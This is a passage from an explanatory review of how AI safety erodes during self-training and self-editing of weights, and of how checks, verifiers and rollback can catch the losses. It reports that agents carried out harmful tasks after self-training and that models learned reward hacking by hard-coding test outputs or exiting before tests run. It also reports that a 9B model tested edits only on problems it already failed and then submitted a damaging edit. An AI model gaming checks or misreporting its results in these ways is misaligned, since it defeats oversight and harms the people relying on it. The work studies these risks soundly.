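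To see how safety is lost during training, they ran Absolute Zero themselves on both 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and repeated HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually. A damage check that compares each candidate only with the incumbent could pass a long series of such small losses, as in bio-creep.

The other kind of self-training in the study uses a self-generated curriculum. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, practises on tasks that a generator makes harder as the agent improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. The agent completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of cases before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on cases involving phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information, but fell from 44.4% to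 12.5% on cases involving reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. These category figures are rough because each category had only about 14 cases, and the percentages imply that some had different numbers of cases before and after.

In one case, a user wanted to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video, with a caption meant to frighten viewers on social media. The agent refused before self-training, but afterwards it opened an image editor, added the caption and saved the file.

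### Other explanations for the scores

SEAgent had also become much better at using a computer. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in a media player, for example, rose from 11.8% to 35.3%. It may therefore have completed more unsafe actions partly because it completed more actions overall. But Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded, and the rate of judged unsafe intent rose in most categories too.

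Greater skill could also affect the HEx-PHI results. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as unsafe. A score of 4 means that the answer broke the rules but did not fully do what the user wanted, so a model that got better at following instructions could appear less safe without refusing less often. RedCode-Gen avoids this problem because an answer counts as a refusal only if the model declines and writes no code.

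The study reports no repeated seeds, error bars or frozen control for self-training. The smaller general model lost 18 safe answers out of 400 on HarmBench, which would not be statistically significant on its own. But every other score also fell, and SALAD-Bench is large enough to make sampling error very small. The evidence that these particular models became less safe is therefore strong, but it does not show how much the loss would vary across repeated training runs. The researchers used direct requests, without tricks to get around refusals, and compared automatic judges with human raters only in other parts of the study.

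The Qwen2.5 models already gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests before any self-training, so their results do not establish what would happen to a model that reliably refuses such requests.

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced safety more than Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning did. The researchers collected the correct solutions from the smaller coding model's self-training and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. The share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers had inspected the training data and found only harmless coding tasks, so filtering out dangerous examples would not have helped.

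The result agrees with *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which finds that a model forgets less when it trains on its own current outputs than when it imitates fixed examples. Self-training may therefore be safer than some alternatives. But the comparison includes only solutions that the model wrote itself, not human-written code.

### Later results on self-training

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested models that were much safer at the start. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, which improves mathematical reasoning through self-generated problems. After each 500-step run, they measured refusals on 520 harmful requests. With EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama. Absolute Zero produced a similar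 decline.

These losses are far too large to be sampling noise. They are also similar enough to count against the claim that damage is hard to predict, at least for refusals of direct requests. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, after which the rates levelled off. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to lower them further, but their own curves do not support this.

However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without making models less safe. Absolute Zero also checks its answers with a program, so verification alone cannot explain the difference. The refusal test of Xu and colleagues was inconclusive about small changes, but it would have shown a loss of 25 points, and it showed none that large. Refusal loss is therefore a common but not inevitable result of self-training.

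Agents can also become less safe without any change to their weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save notes from completed tasks and consult them later. The tasks were all harmless, but the notes made the agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. In a web browsing test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the notes, the rates were 38% and 17%. The effect therefore came from the content of the notes, which described how to complete a task but not when to refuse one. Training data made up only of completed tasks may have a similar effect, though this experiment did not test it.

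Shao and colleagues found that such changes can also be sudden. They simulated a customer-service agent that remembered how customers had rated its actions. Its safety remained stable for about fifty rounds. Then it gave a refund in response to an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and began offering refunds inappropriately.

### Evidence from ordinary weight updates

Researchers already knew that harmless training data could weaken refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this for common datasets of instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They were concerned that customers could accidentally make a model less safe when adapting it for their own use.

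The choice of harmless training examples also affects safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues (2024), who found that models became less safe when trained on harmless examples selected to resemble harmful ones in their gradients or in the model's internal activity. *Safety Offset Learning* examines when correcting excessive refusals, by training a model on harmless requests it used to refuse, also makes it comply with harmful ones.

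Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this in models trained to write insecure code and called it emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. One version of the steering raised the honesty score to 79.4%, above its original level, but still left 24.2% of answers misaligned.

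Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven, so the result depends on the test questions. The damage was also partly predictable, because the model's internal activity on a question before the training helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers could use such predictions to choose questions for a damage check, though someone would still have to think of the questions.

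The training data in these experiments was deliberately bad, unlike the harmless tasks in Absolute Zero. But a self-training system might produce similar data by accident. If its verifier checks only whether a program works, it will accept a working program with a security flaw, and the model will train on it.

Reinforcement learning can also produce bad examples through reward hacking. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies this with 103 programming problems whose tests contain wrong answers. A model can still pass by ending the program before the tests run or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The control models were trained in a version of the environment without these loopholes, which helps separate the effect of reward hacking from that of reinforcement learning in general.

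Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that models can learn reward hacking even when only 1% of their training examples contain it. Later reinforcement learning made the behaviour more frequent and spread it to other kinds of task. Their examples came from another model, but the result suggests that a self-training system's verifier has to be very accurate. If one in a hundred accepted solutions exploits a faulty test, the model may learn to exploit such tests more often, and the next round's training data would then contain more of these solutions.

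### Attempts to keep or restore safety

The simplest remedy is to add safety training after self-training. Shao and colleagues trained the smaller general Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a safety dataset to prefer the safer answer in each pair. Self-training had lowered the model's share of safe answers on HarmBench from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the safety training raised it to 62.75%, regaining 13 of the 18 safe answers lost. Both the drop and the recovery are small enough to be uncertain. The researchers also did this only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeating the safety training after every round of self-training would stop losses from building up.

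Another option is to mix refusals into the training data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) finds that in ordinary fine-tuning, a small set of refusals can preserve safety if it covers many kinds of harm. The risk is over-refusal, in which a model also rejects harmless requests. When Zhao and colleagues added notes about refusals to their agents' memories, the agents became safer but turned down more legitimate tasks.

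Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during self-training. Penalising answers that a separate safety model rated as harmful reduced it, but also reduced the gains in capability. Their own method looks inside the network for features (patterns of internal activity) that contribute to refusals, and selects fewer than 2% of them. It then changes the training objective to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

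where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$ measures how far the selected features have moved from their original activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues report that refusals stayed above 95% while capability rose as much as in unconstrained self-training.

These features are only part of the mechanism. When the researchers switched them off completely in the Llama model, it still refused 48.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.2%. The paper gives two values for $\lambda$, 0.1 and 0.8. The lower value is hard to reconcile with the reported result, because refusals reached only about 90% at 0.5. At 0.8, the model refused up to 18% of harmless requests, which many users would find unacceptable.

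Self-training can remedy safety losses if its data includes refusals. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares ways of making reasoning models safer. Fixed examples written by the model itself worked better than examples from another model, and training on the model's current answers worked better still, with less loss of reasoning ability. These results make it hard to blame the safety losses on self-generated data as such. A more plausible cause is that the training rewards only success at tasks.

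*Shallow Beliefs* first trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it learned to cheat on programming tests, but they did not.

### What a damage check needs to test

A damage check for safety needs several kinds of test, because each can miss losses that another would find:

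- Direct harmful requests, including some in the same format as the training tasks. The Absolute Zero coding models lost far more refusals on malicious programs than their other safety scores would suggest.
- Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests matched pairs, since a higher refusal rate does not necessarily make a model safer. A model that refuses everything would pass a test that contained only harmful requests.
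- Actions as well as answers, if the system can use a computer. Asking an agent about phishing does not reveal whether it will click on a suspicious link.
- Honesty, reward hacking and open questions unrelated to the training. Emergent misalignment can appear there even when the training concerned only code or finance.

The check also has to identify refusals reliably. *SafeSteer* (2026) adds a language model judge to correct errors made by searching for standard refusal phrases. Developers should use the same judge and prompts for the incumbent, the candidate and a frozen control.

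Developers need more requests to detect a smaller loss. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, want an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, and collect one answer per request from each model. Detecting a fall in refusals from 98% to 72%, close to what Liu and colleagues found, then takes about two dozen requests. Detecting a fall from 98% to 95% takes about 460, and detecting one from 64% to 59.5% takes about 1,400, more than three times as many as HarmBench contains. As with the mathematics problems, a paired comparison can reduce these numbers.

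For rare failures, even a perfect score proves little. If the model complies with a fraction $p$ of harmful requests, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To bring this down to 5%, the developers need

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A model that refuses all 300 requests in a test may still comply with 1% of similar ones. Ruling out a compliance rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 different requests.

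Proposed changes need to be tested as well as read, because a change that looks harmless can still weaken safety behaviour. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise the steps by which an agent wrote code. The resulting procedure looked harmless: the agent wrote three solutions and combined them into a final answer. But its refusal rate for requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the last step favoured more detailed solutions, which could also be more harmful.

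No list of tests covers every possible change. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users excessively, a fault that a test of refusals alone would have missed. Shao and colleagues did not test for social bias or wasted computing resources. They recommend testing safety before deploying each change, recording every change, and keeping a reliable way to restore an earlier version, but they did not test these measures together.

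## Experiments in which a model edits its own weights

A model that writes new values into its own weights has no gradient to guide it, so it has to find a useful change among billions of weights by inspecting them and trying edits. One bad edit can leave it unable to answer anything.

### A stronger model edits a smaller one

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT began by having one model edit another's weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 blog post, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 800 million parameters. The small model often repeated itself until its answer reached the length limit. This happened in 85 of the first 96 answers, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Astra worked in a Python session and could run the small model at most 50 times, on practice problems. It traced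 the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The session took about 20 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

The small Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. This gain is weak evidence that the edit did no damage, because a model that can hardly finish an answer has little measurable ability to lose. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that seldom repeats itself, but raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The Qwen edit seems to have removed an obstacle to finishing answers without adding any mathematical ability.

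Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, also reproduced the part of the post about networks that Astra had written from scratch. Astra's networks for the computer game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in their three runs, against 517 in the original. Their main findings do not include a repeat of the Qwen edit, but they report a criticism by another researcher, Pyke, that its gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the settings were the same before and after the edit. The comparison was therefore fair for those settings, but users with different ones may see much less improvement.

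### What the model could read, change and test

Fan and colleagues gave the job to the model that was to be edited. They took four sizes of Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and asked each to become better at competition mathematics by changing its own weights. A session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. In each turn, the model wrote a short explanation and took one action:

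- It could run Python code, up to 200 times, to read weights and write new ones. The software switched gradients off and refused code that trained a model, loaded one or used the internet.
- It could answer practice problems with its original weights, its edited weights or both.
- It could read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

The last two actions shared a budget of 20 "forward passes". A forward pass is usually one run of the network over some text, but here it means one request, which could cover up to 512 answers, so the budget allowed a lot of testing.

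The model could edit most of its weights, but not those in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, or the unembedding layer, which turns numbers back into words. It also could not multiply a whole matrix by a constant, since that would have acted like a change in the sampling settings.

When the model requested answers from both the original and the edited weights, the software ran a paired test, giving both versions the same problems and seeds. It reported the average difference in accuracy, the standard error of that difference, and how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Two runs of identical weights with identical seeds can still diverge, as Xu and colleagues also found, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the edit had an effect.

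The edits were active only during these test runs. The model wrote all its code with its original weights, so a broken edit could not impair its reasoning on the next turn.

The software submitted whatever edit was on disk at the end of a session, so the model had to delete an edit to withdraw it. In its first session, the 27B model put the deletion code in its last message, but the software did not run code in a session's last message, so the rejected edit stayed on disk. Fan and colleagues count the edit as withdrawn, in line with the model's stated decision. A deployed system with the same bug would have put the rejected edit into use.

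### One edit in two dimensions

Many of the 27B model's edits weakened what a layer writes along one direction of the hidden state. If $W$ is a matrix through which the layer writes its output, the edit is

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the fraction to remove. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show what happens. Take

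$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The product $u^{\top}W$ is $(3, 4)$. Multiplying by $u$ and then by 0.05 gives the amount to subtract, and the edited matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.91 & -0.12 \\ -0.12 & 4.84 \end{pmatrix}$$

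The edit changes every entry of the matrix but changes its output only along $u$. For the input $(2, 1)$, the original matrix outputs $(10, 5)$ and the edited one outputs $(9.7, 4.6)$. The component along $u$ shrinks by 5%, from 10 to 9.5, while the perpendicular component stays at 5.

To find $u$, the model averaged its hidden states at layer 8 over 20 practice answers that had finished, then over 20 that had run out of tokens. It took $u$ as the direction from the first average to the second and removed 5% of that direction from the layer's two output matrices. The idea was that $u$ carried whatever kept the model reasoning for too long.

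The model chose layer 8 only after trying layer 56 and then layer 48. It started with late layers because the two kinds of answers differed most there, but its tests mostly showed harm. In one test, one wrong answer became right and six right answers became wrong. The difference between the two kinds of answers was much smaller at layer 8.

A correct diagnosis had also failed to produce a useful edit in the earlier session. The model had found that one of its endlessly repeating answers returned to almost the same hidden state every 32 tokens, and Fan and colleagues confirmed this. The model then removed half of the corresponding direction from ten matrices. The edited version did better on ten problems the model had picked, all with repeating answers, but not on a broader set of thirty, so the model decided to withdraw the edit.

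*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding. This matters to anyone who hopes to accept edits without first testing them on new problems. The 27B model could not predict which of its edits would help, even with access to its own weights, hidden states and failed answers.

### Results at four sizes

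Fan and colleagues ran one complete session for each model size with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They ran a second session for the 27B model with a limit of 4,096, which made its tests much faster. The last column shows accuracy on problems that no session had used.

| Model | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | Outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | No edit | – |
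| 4B | 12% | 17 | Withdrawn | – |
| 9B | 37% | 18 | Submitted | 47.5% → 0% |
| 27B, first session | 25% | 5 | Withdrawn | – |
| 27B, second session | 12% | 15 | Submitted | 57.2% → 58.3% |

The 2B model wrote that it was a text model with no weights to edit. The 4B model added random noise and made other guesses. In each of its 17 tests, the original version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding changes until the edit covered 240 matrices and vectors, then withdrew them all with one forward pass left.

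The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so its score could not fall. It wrote that the changes "made things worse or had no effect", but submitted them anyway. The edited model answered every problem with garbled text that ran to the length limit. Almost any outside test on ordinary mathematics problems would have caught this, provided that failing the test blocked the edit. Showing the model the result might not have been enough, given how the 4B model responded to seventeen bad results.

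The 27B model's gain of 1.1 points on new problems is small. In the model's own tests, the same edit had gained 7.3 points, from 22.4% to 29.6%, but those tests used the shorter length limit and just 39 practice problems, from the set in which the model had looked for the edit. The test on new problems was much larger, with 490 problems and eight answers to each, and Fan and colleagues fixed its rules in advance. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the edit had no effect, was 0.038. That is significant at the 5% level for a single test, but not at the 2.5% level that the declining error budget described earlier allows for a first attempt.

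Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. The smaller models did fail in cruder ways, but the evidence comes from only one session per model. The 27B model also failed to improve itself at the length limit that all sizes shared, and the smaller models were never run with the faster tests.

### Eight sessions with a check before submission

In a second set of sessions, Fan and colleagues reserved 300 practice problems that the 27B model could neither read nor use. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit once on 256 of these problems, with two answers to each and a limit of 4,096 tokens, and showed the model the result. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, first in this check and then on the same 490 held-out problems as before. The edits to bias and decay rate change how fast old information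 fades from the running summary of the text that some layers keep.

| Session | Edit | Check | Decision | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias +3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3 | None kept | – | Withdrawn | – |
| 4 | None kept | – | Withdrawn | – |
| 5 | Log decay rate +0.5 in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn | – |
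| 6 | Log decay rate −0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn | – |
| 7 | None kept | – | Withdrawn | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias +0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

Session 8's edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, and session 2's raised it to 61.3%. Gains this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001 for both). Session 1's true gain could easily be zero.

Session 2 used the formula above with $\alpha = 5$, which multiplies the output along $u$ by $1-5 = -4$, reversing it and quadrupling its size. In the two-dimensional example, the output along $u$ would go from 10 to −40, and the matrix would output $(-20, -35)$ instead of $(10, 5)$. Someone who saw this edit without the test results would probably expect it to wreck the model.

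The check on reserved problems led directly to two of the five withdrawals. In the other three sessions, the model had already rejected everything based on its own tests. Nobody evaluated the withdrawn edits on the held-out problems, so the number of good edits lost is unknown. The check also predicted the size of gains poorly. It showed the same gain in sessions 1 and 8, 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, but in the final evaluation their edits improved scores by 0.5 and 6.6 points, respectively. This may be partly because the check cut answers off at a quarter of the length allowed in the final evaluation.

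The standard in the instructions was clearly fewer answers lost to the original failure and no significant loss of accuracy, but the model judged for itself whether an edit met it. Because no threshold decided the outcome, this was also not quite an acceptance test in the sense used here.

The check alone may not explain the difference between 6.6 points and the 1.1 points of the session without it. In the second set of sessions, the model could also test up to four edits side by side, was told to test the parts of an edit separately, had half an hour more, and used a Python session sealed off from other files. The second set also included eight attempts, with an average gain of 1.4 points if each withdrawal counts as no change.

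The steady rise that Fan and colleagues report in the accuracy of the model in use depends on the order of the sessions. Each session started from the original weights, and the check compared the edit with those weights, not with the best version so far. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so they could just as well have come in another order. If session 8 had come before session 2, the accuracy of the "model in use" would have dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. Only one of the six possible orders of the three submitted edits gives a steady rise.

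The experiment therefore does not show what happens when edits accumulate, such as whether a second edit would undo the first or a fifth would cause the kind of gradual decline seen in SEAL with gradient training. Fan and colleagues list a session run by an already edited model as future work. They report two earlier sessions under a previous version of the rules, neither of which led to a submission, and no sessions after the eighth.

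### More finished answers

The 27B model's own diagnosis was that too many of its answers ran out of tokens. The shares in this table come from the 490 held-out problems. The last column shows correct answers as a share of finished answers.

| Version | Unfinished | Correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| After session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
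| After session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The edits made the model finish more often, and the finished answers were right about as often as before. This still helps a user with the same length limit, and it takes no extra computing per answer. The similar accuracy may hide a slight improvement in reasoning, since the answers that newly finish probably belong to harder problems. But as with the wordy student model of Xu and colleagues, the score mostly reflects the length limit. Only about one in six of the original model's unfinished answers had fallen into repetition. A longer limit might let some of the others finish without any change to the weights, though it would take more computing.

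### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails to help, either the model could not find a useful change or none existed. To distinguish these cases, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of the matrix's values. Noise of 20 or 60 times the spread had left accuracy about the same, but at 200 the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt.

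The model first guessed, wrongly, that the fault was in the earliest layers. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. In one matrix, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix it examined exceeded 162 times. The model wrote a rule that capped every weight at 15 times the median, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others.

On 200 held-out problems, the damaged copy's score rose from 0% to 33.0% after the repair, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also raised the copy's score from 7.3% to 70.2% on six tests with images, which the model had not used in the session. The undamaged model scored 84.3% on these tests. Copies of the smaller models, damaged in the same way, stayed at 0%.

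Fan and colleagues then tested the two parts of the repair separately. Changing only the damaged matrix brought the copy to 55.0%, close to the undamaged model, while changing only the other 19 matrices left it solving one problem out of 200. The extra changes therefore lowered the full repair's score by 22 points, to 33%. The model did not detect this loss because its tests compared the repaired copy with a version that solved nothing, which made 33% look like a large improvement. Testing each change separately, as the later sessions required, could have revealed the loss.

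Rollback would have restored all 58.5%. The repair also required an undamaged model to perform it, and anyone who has that model can copy its weights. Fan and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a model can locate a fault in a network like itself, and the 27B model did. The experiment is not a reason to keep fewer backups.

### Other abilities, safety and human approval

The 27B model's edits to its own undamaged weights were tested only on mathematics problems. Only the repaired copy was tested on images, and no experiment tested refusals or other safety behaviour. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), from an automated newsroom, notes that the word "safety" appears only once in the paper, in the conclusion. The newsroom had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

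By the model's own account, session 8's edit makes 48 layers forget earlier text faster so that long reasoning gets stuck less. This could also make the model worse at recalling a detail from the start of a long document, which a short mathematics problem would not reveal. Safety behaviour can also depend on a single direction of the kind these edits target, as Andy Arditi and colleagues argued for refusals in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Removing a direction because it lengthens answers may therefore change other behaviour too.

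Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, do measure such damage, in a benchmark where language models edit other networks. Apart from two small penalties for large edits and heavy computing, the score is

$$S^{+}e^{-2.23D}$$

where $S^{+}$ is the gain on the target task, from 0 to 1, and $D$ the loss on other tests. A full repair that costs 10% elsewhere scores 0.80, and one that costs 30% still scores 0.51, so the damage lowers the score without vetoing the edit. In the track for repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 on the nine of thirteen tasks it attempted. None of the models came close to a repair fitted with gradients when the patient was a language model. These figures are lower bounds, because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them.

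The benchmark also mixes requests that no small edit can fulfil with hard but possible ones. The three Claude models told them apart at about chance level. The 27B model of Fan and colleagues often did recognise that it had nothing worth submitting, but it could run its edited self on hundreds of problems, whereas *WeightBench* strictly limits test runs. It probably relied more on the paired tests than on anything it found in the weights.

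Fan and colleagues write that learning in use needs "cheap checks and rollbacks", and that a person should confirm each new version a model makes of itself after it has been evaluated for safety as well as for the task. Edits are easy to undo in their set-up because each one is a list of replaced weights and the original stays on disk. They add that each change is code, so people can read, compare and revert it like a change to a program.

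Someone reading the code can see what an edit changed but not what the change does. A person asked to confirm session 8's edit would see an instruction to add 0.5 to a bias in 48 layers, and a better mathematics score. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra plain weights to inspect without running anything. Astra identified a malicious add-on to a language model in 23 of 32 cases, but never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

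## Experiments that compare checked with unchecked training

To learn whether a check keeps a model from getting worse during self-training, researchers have to run the same training with and without the check. A decline alone doesn't prove that a check would have prevented it. The experiments below mostly vary one component at a time, such as the verification rule, the acceptance test or the stock of old versions.

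### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A rule that looks only at final answers keeps some solutions that are right by luck. For example, a solution may contain the line "9 × 5 = 50" and still end in the correct answer, 45. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested whether removing such solutions makes self-training more reliable. In each round, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems, trained on a selection of them, and moved on to the next round. Five runs differed in the selection:

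- No verification kept one random solution to each problem.
- The answer check kept every solution that ended in the known answer, as STaR does.
- The majority vote kept every solution that agreed with the most frequent answer.
- Verified Self-Improvement (VSI) kept solutions with the right answer whose reasoning also passed three automatic checks. A computer-algebra program recomputed the arithmetic, a text search looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and a set of rules rejected impossible results, such as a negative number of people.
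- VSI with preference training also taught the model to prefer solutions that passed every check to solutions that had only the right answer.

The table shows the percentage of 1,319 test problems solved. The last column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much the model's solutions to the same problem overlap in wording.

| Selection | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Self-BLEU, rounds 1 to 5 |
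|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 0.32 → 0.64 |
| Answer check | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 0.31 → 0.40 |
| VSI | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| VSI with preference training | 80.5 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 0.30 → 0.34 |

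Without verification, the model ended 7.3 points below its starting score, and its solutions became much more alike. On MATH-500, which is harder and was not part of the training, its score fell from 45.5% to 41.4% without verification but rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with VSI.

These figures also indicate that an acceptance test requiring each candidate to outscore the incumbent would have kept the unverified loop at 82.1%, its first candidate's score, instead of the 73.2% it fell to. The loop with the answer check would have kept 86.6% instead of 85.8%, and every VSI candidate would have passed. The test would have prevented most of the damage in the unverified loop, but only better training data took the model to 91%.

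Checking against known answers helped surprisingly little compared with taking a majority vote among the model's own answers. The majority vote scored only 0.7 points lower on the school problems and did better on MATH-500, with 48.0% against 46.2%. Zhang puts the variation between evaluation runs at one to two points, so the difference on the school problems could be noise. The model already solved about 80% of the school problems, and majority votes are most reliable when the model is usually right.

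VSI's lead of about five points over the answer check is less likely to be noise, but it has several possible causes. In the first round, the VSI model trained on 30,983 solutions and the answer-check model on 46,836. A control that dropped a random third of the correct solutions would have shown how much the smaller quantity mattered. The unverified model trained on only 7,473 solutions, about a sixth as many as the answer-check model. It therefore received far fewer weight updates and still got worse, so bad data is a likelier cause of its decline than too much training.

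Length limits may also have affected the results. The model had to finish its training solutions within 1,536 tokens and its test answers within 2,048. Any rule that requires a final answer removes most unfinished solutions, whereas random selection keeps them. The unverified model may therefore have trained partly on unfinished solutions. The paper gives no figures for unfinished answers.

The reasoning checks are also lenient. A solution passes the arithmetic check if 80% of the calculations that the program finds are correct. It also passes if the program finds none, which happened in about a fifth of the first-round solutions with correct answers. If fewer than 500 solutions pass all the checks, the threshold drops to 50%. This keeps the training going but lowers the standard when the model is performing worst. The paper reports no spread across training seeds, and the statement in its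 discussion that the stability of each approach over many rounds "remains to be confirmed" is hard to reconcile with its own table.

VSI suits school mathematics because a computer-algebra program can recheck the sums. Zhang expects every other subject to need its own checker. No comparable program exists for translation.

### How reliable a verifier must be

Even in mathematics, verifiers make mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many of them training can tolerate. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a right answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the data that remains if

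$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi$$

which is the same as

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With no verifier, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are equal and $p_\star$ is 0.5, so the model must be right more often than wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises $p_\star$ to 0.75, so the model can be wrong almost three times out of four.

In Feng and colleagues' mathematical setting, a simple classifier learns to sort points into two groups from unlimited data. If $p$ is below $p_\star$, the classifier becomes perfect, but if $p$ is above it, the classifier learns the opposite of the true labels and gets everything wrong. Real training has no such sudden switch. In one simulation with limited data, an imperfect verifier worked best with about 10,000 examples, and adding more made the result worse.

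The researchers then trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that a program can check exactly. Its first answer was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases. The candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, so its ratings were a poor way to pick out the correct answers.

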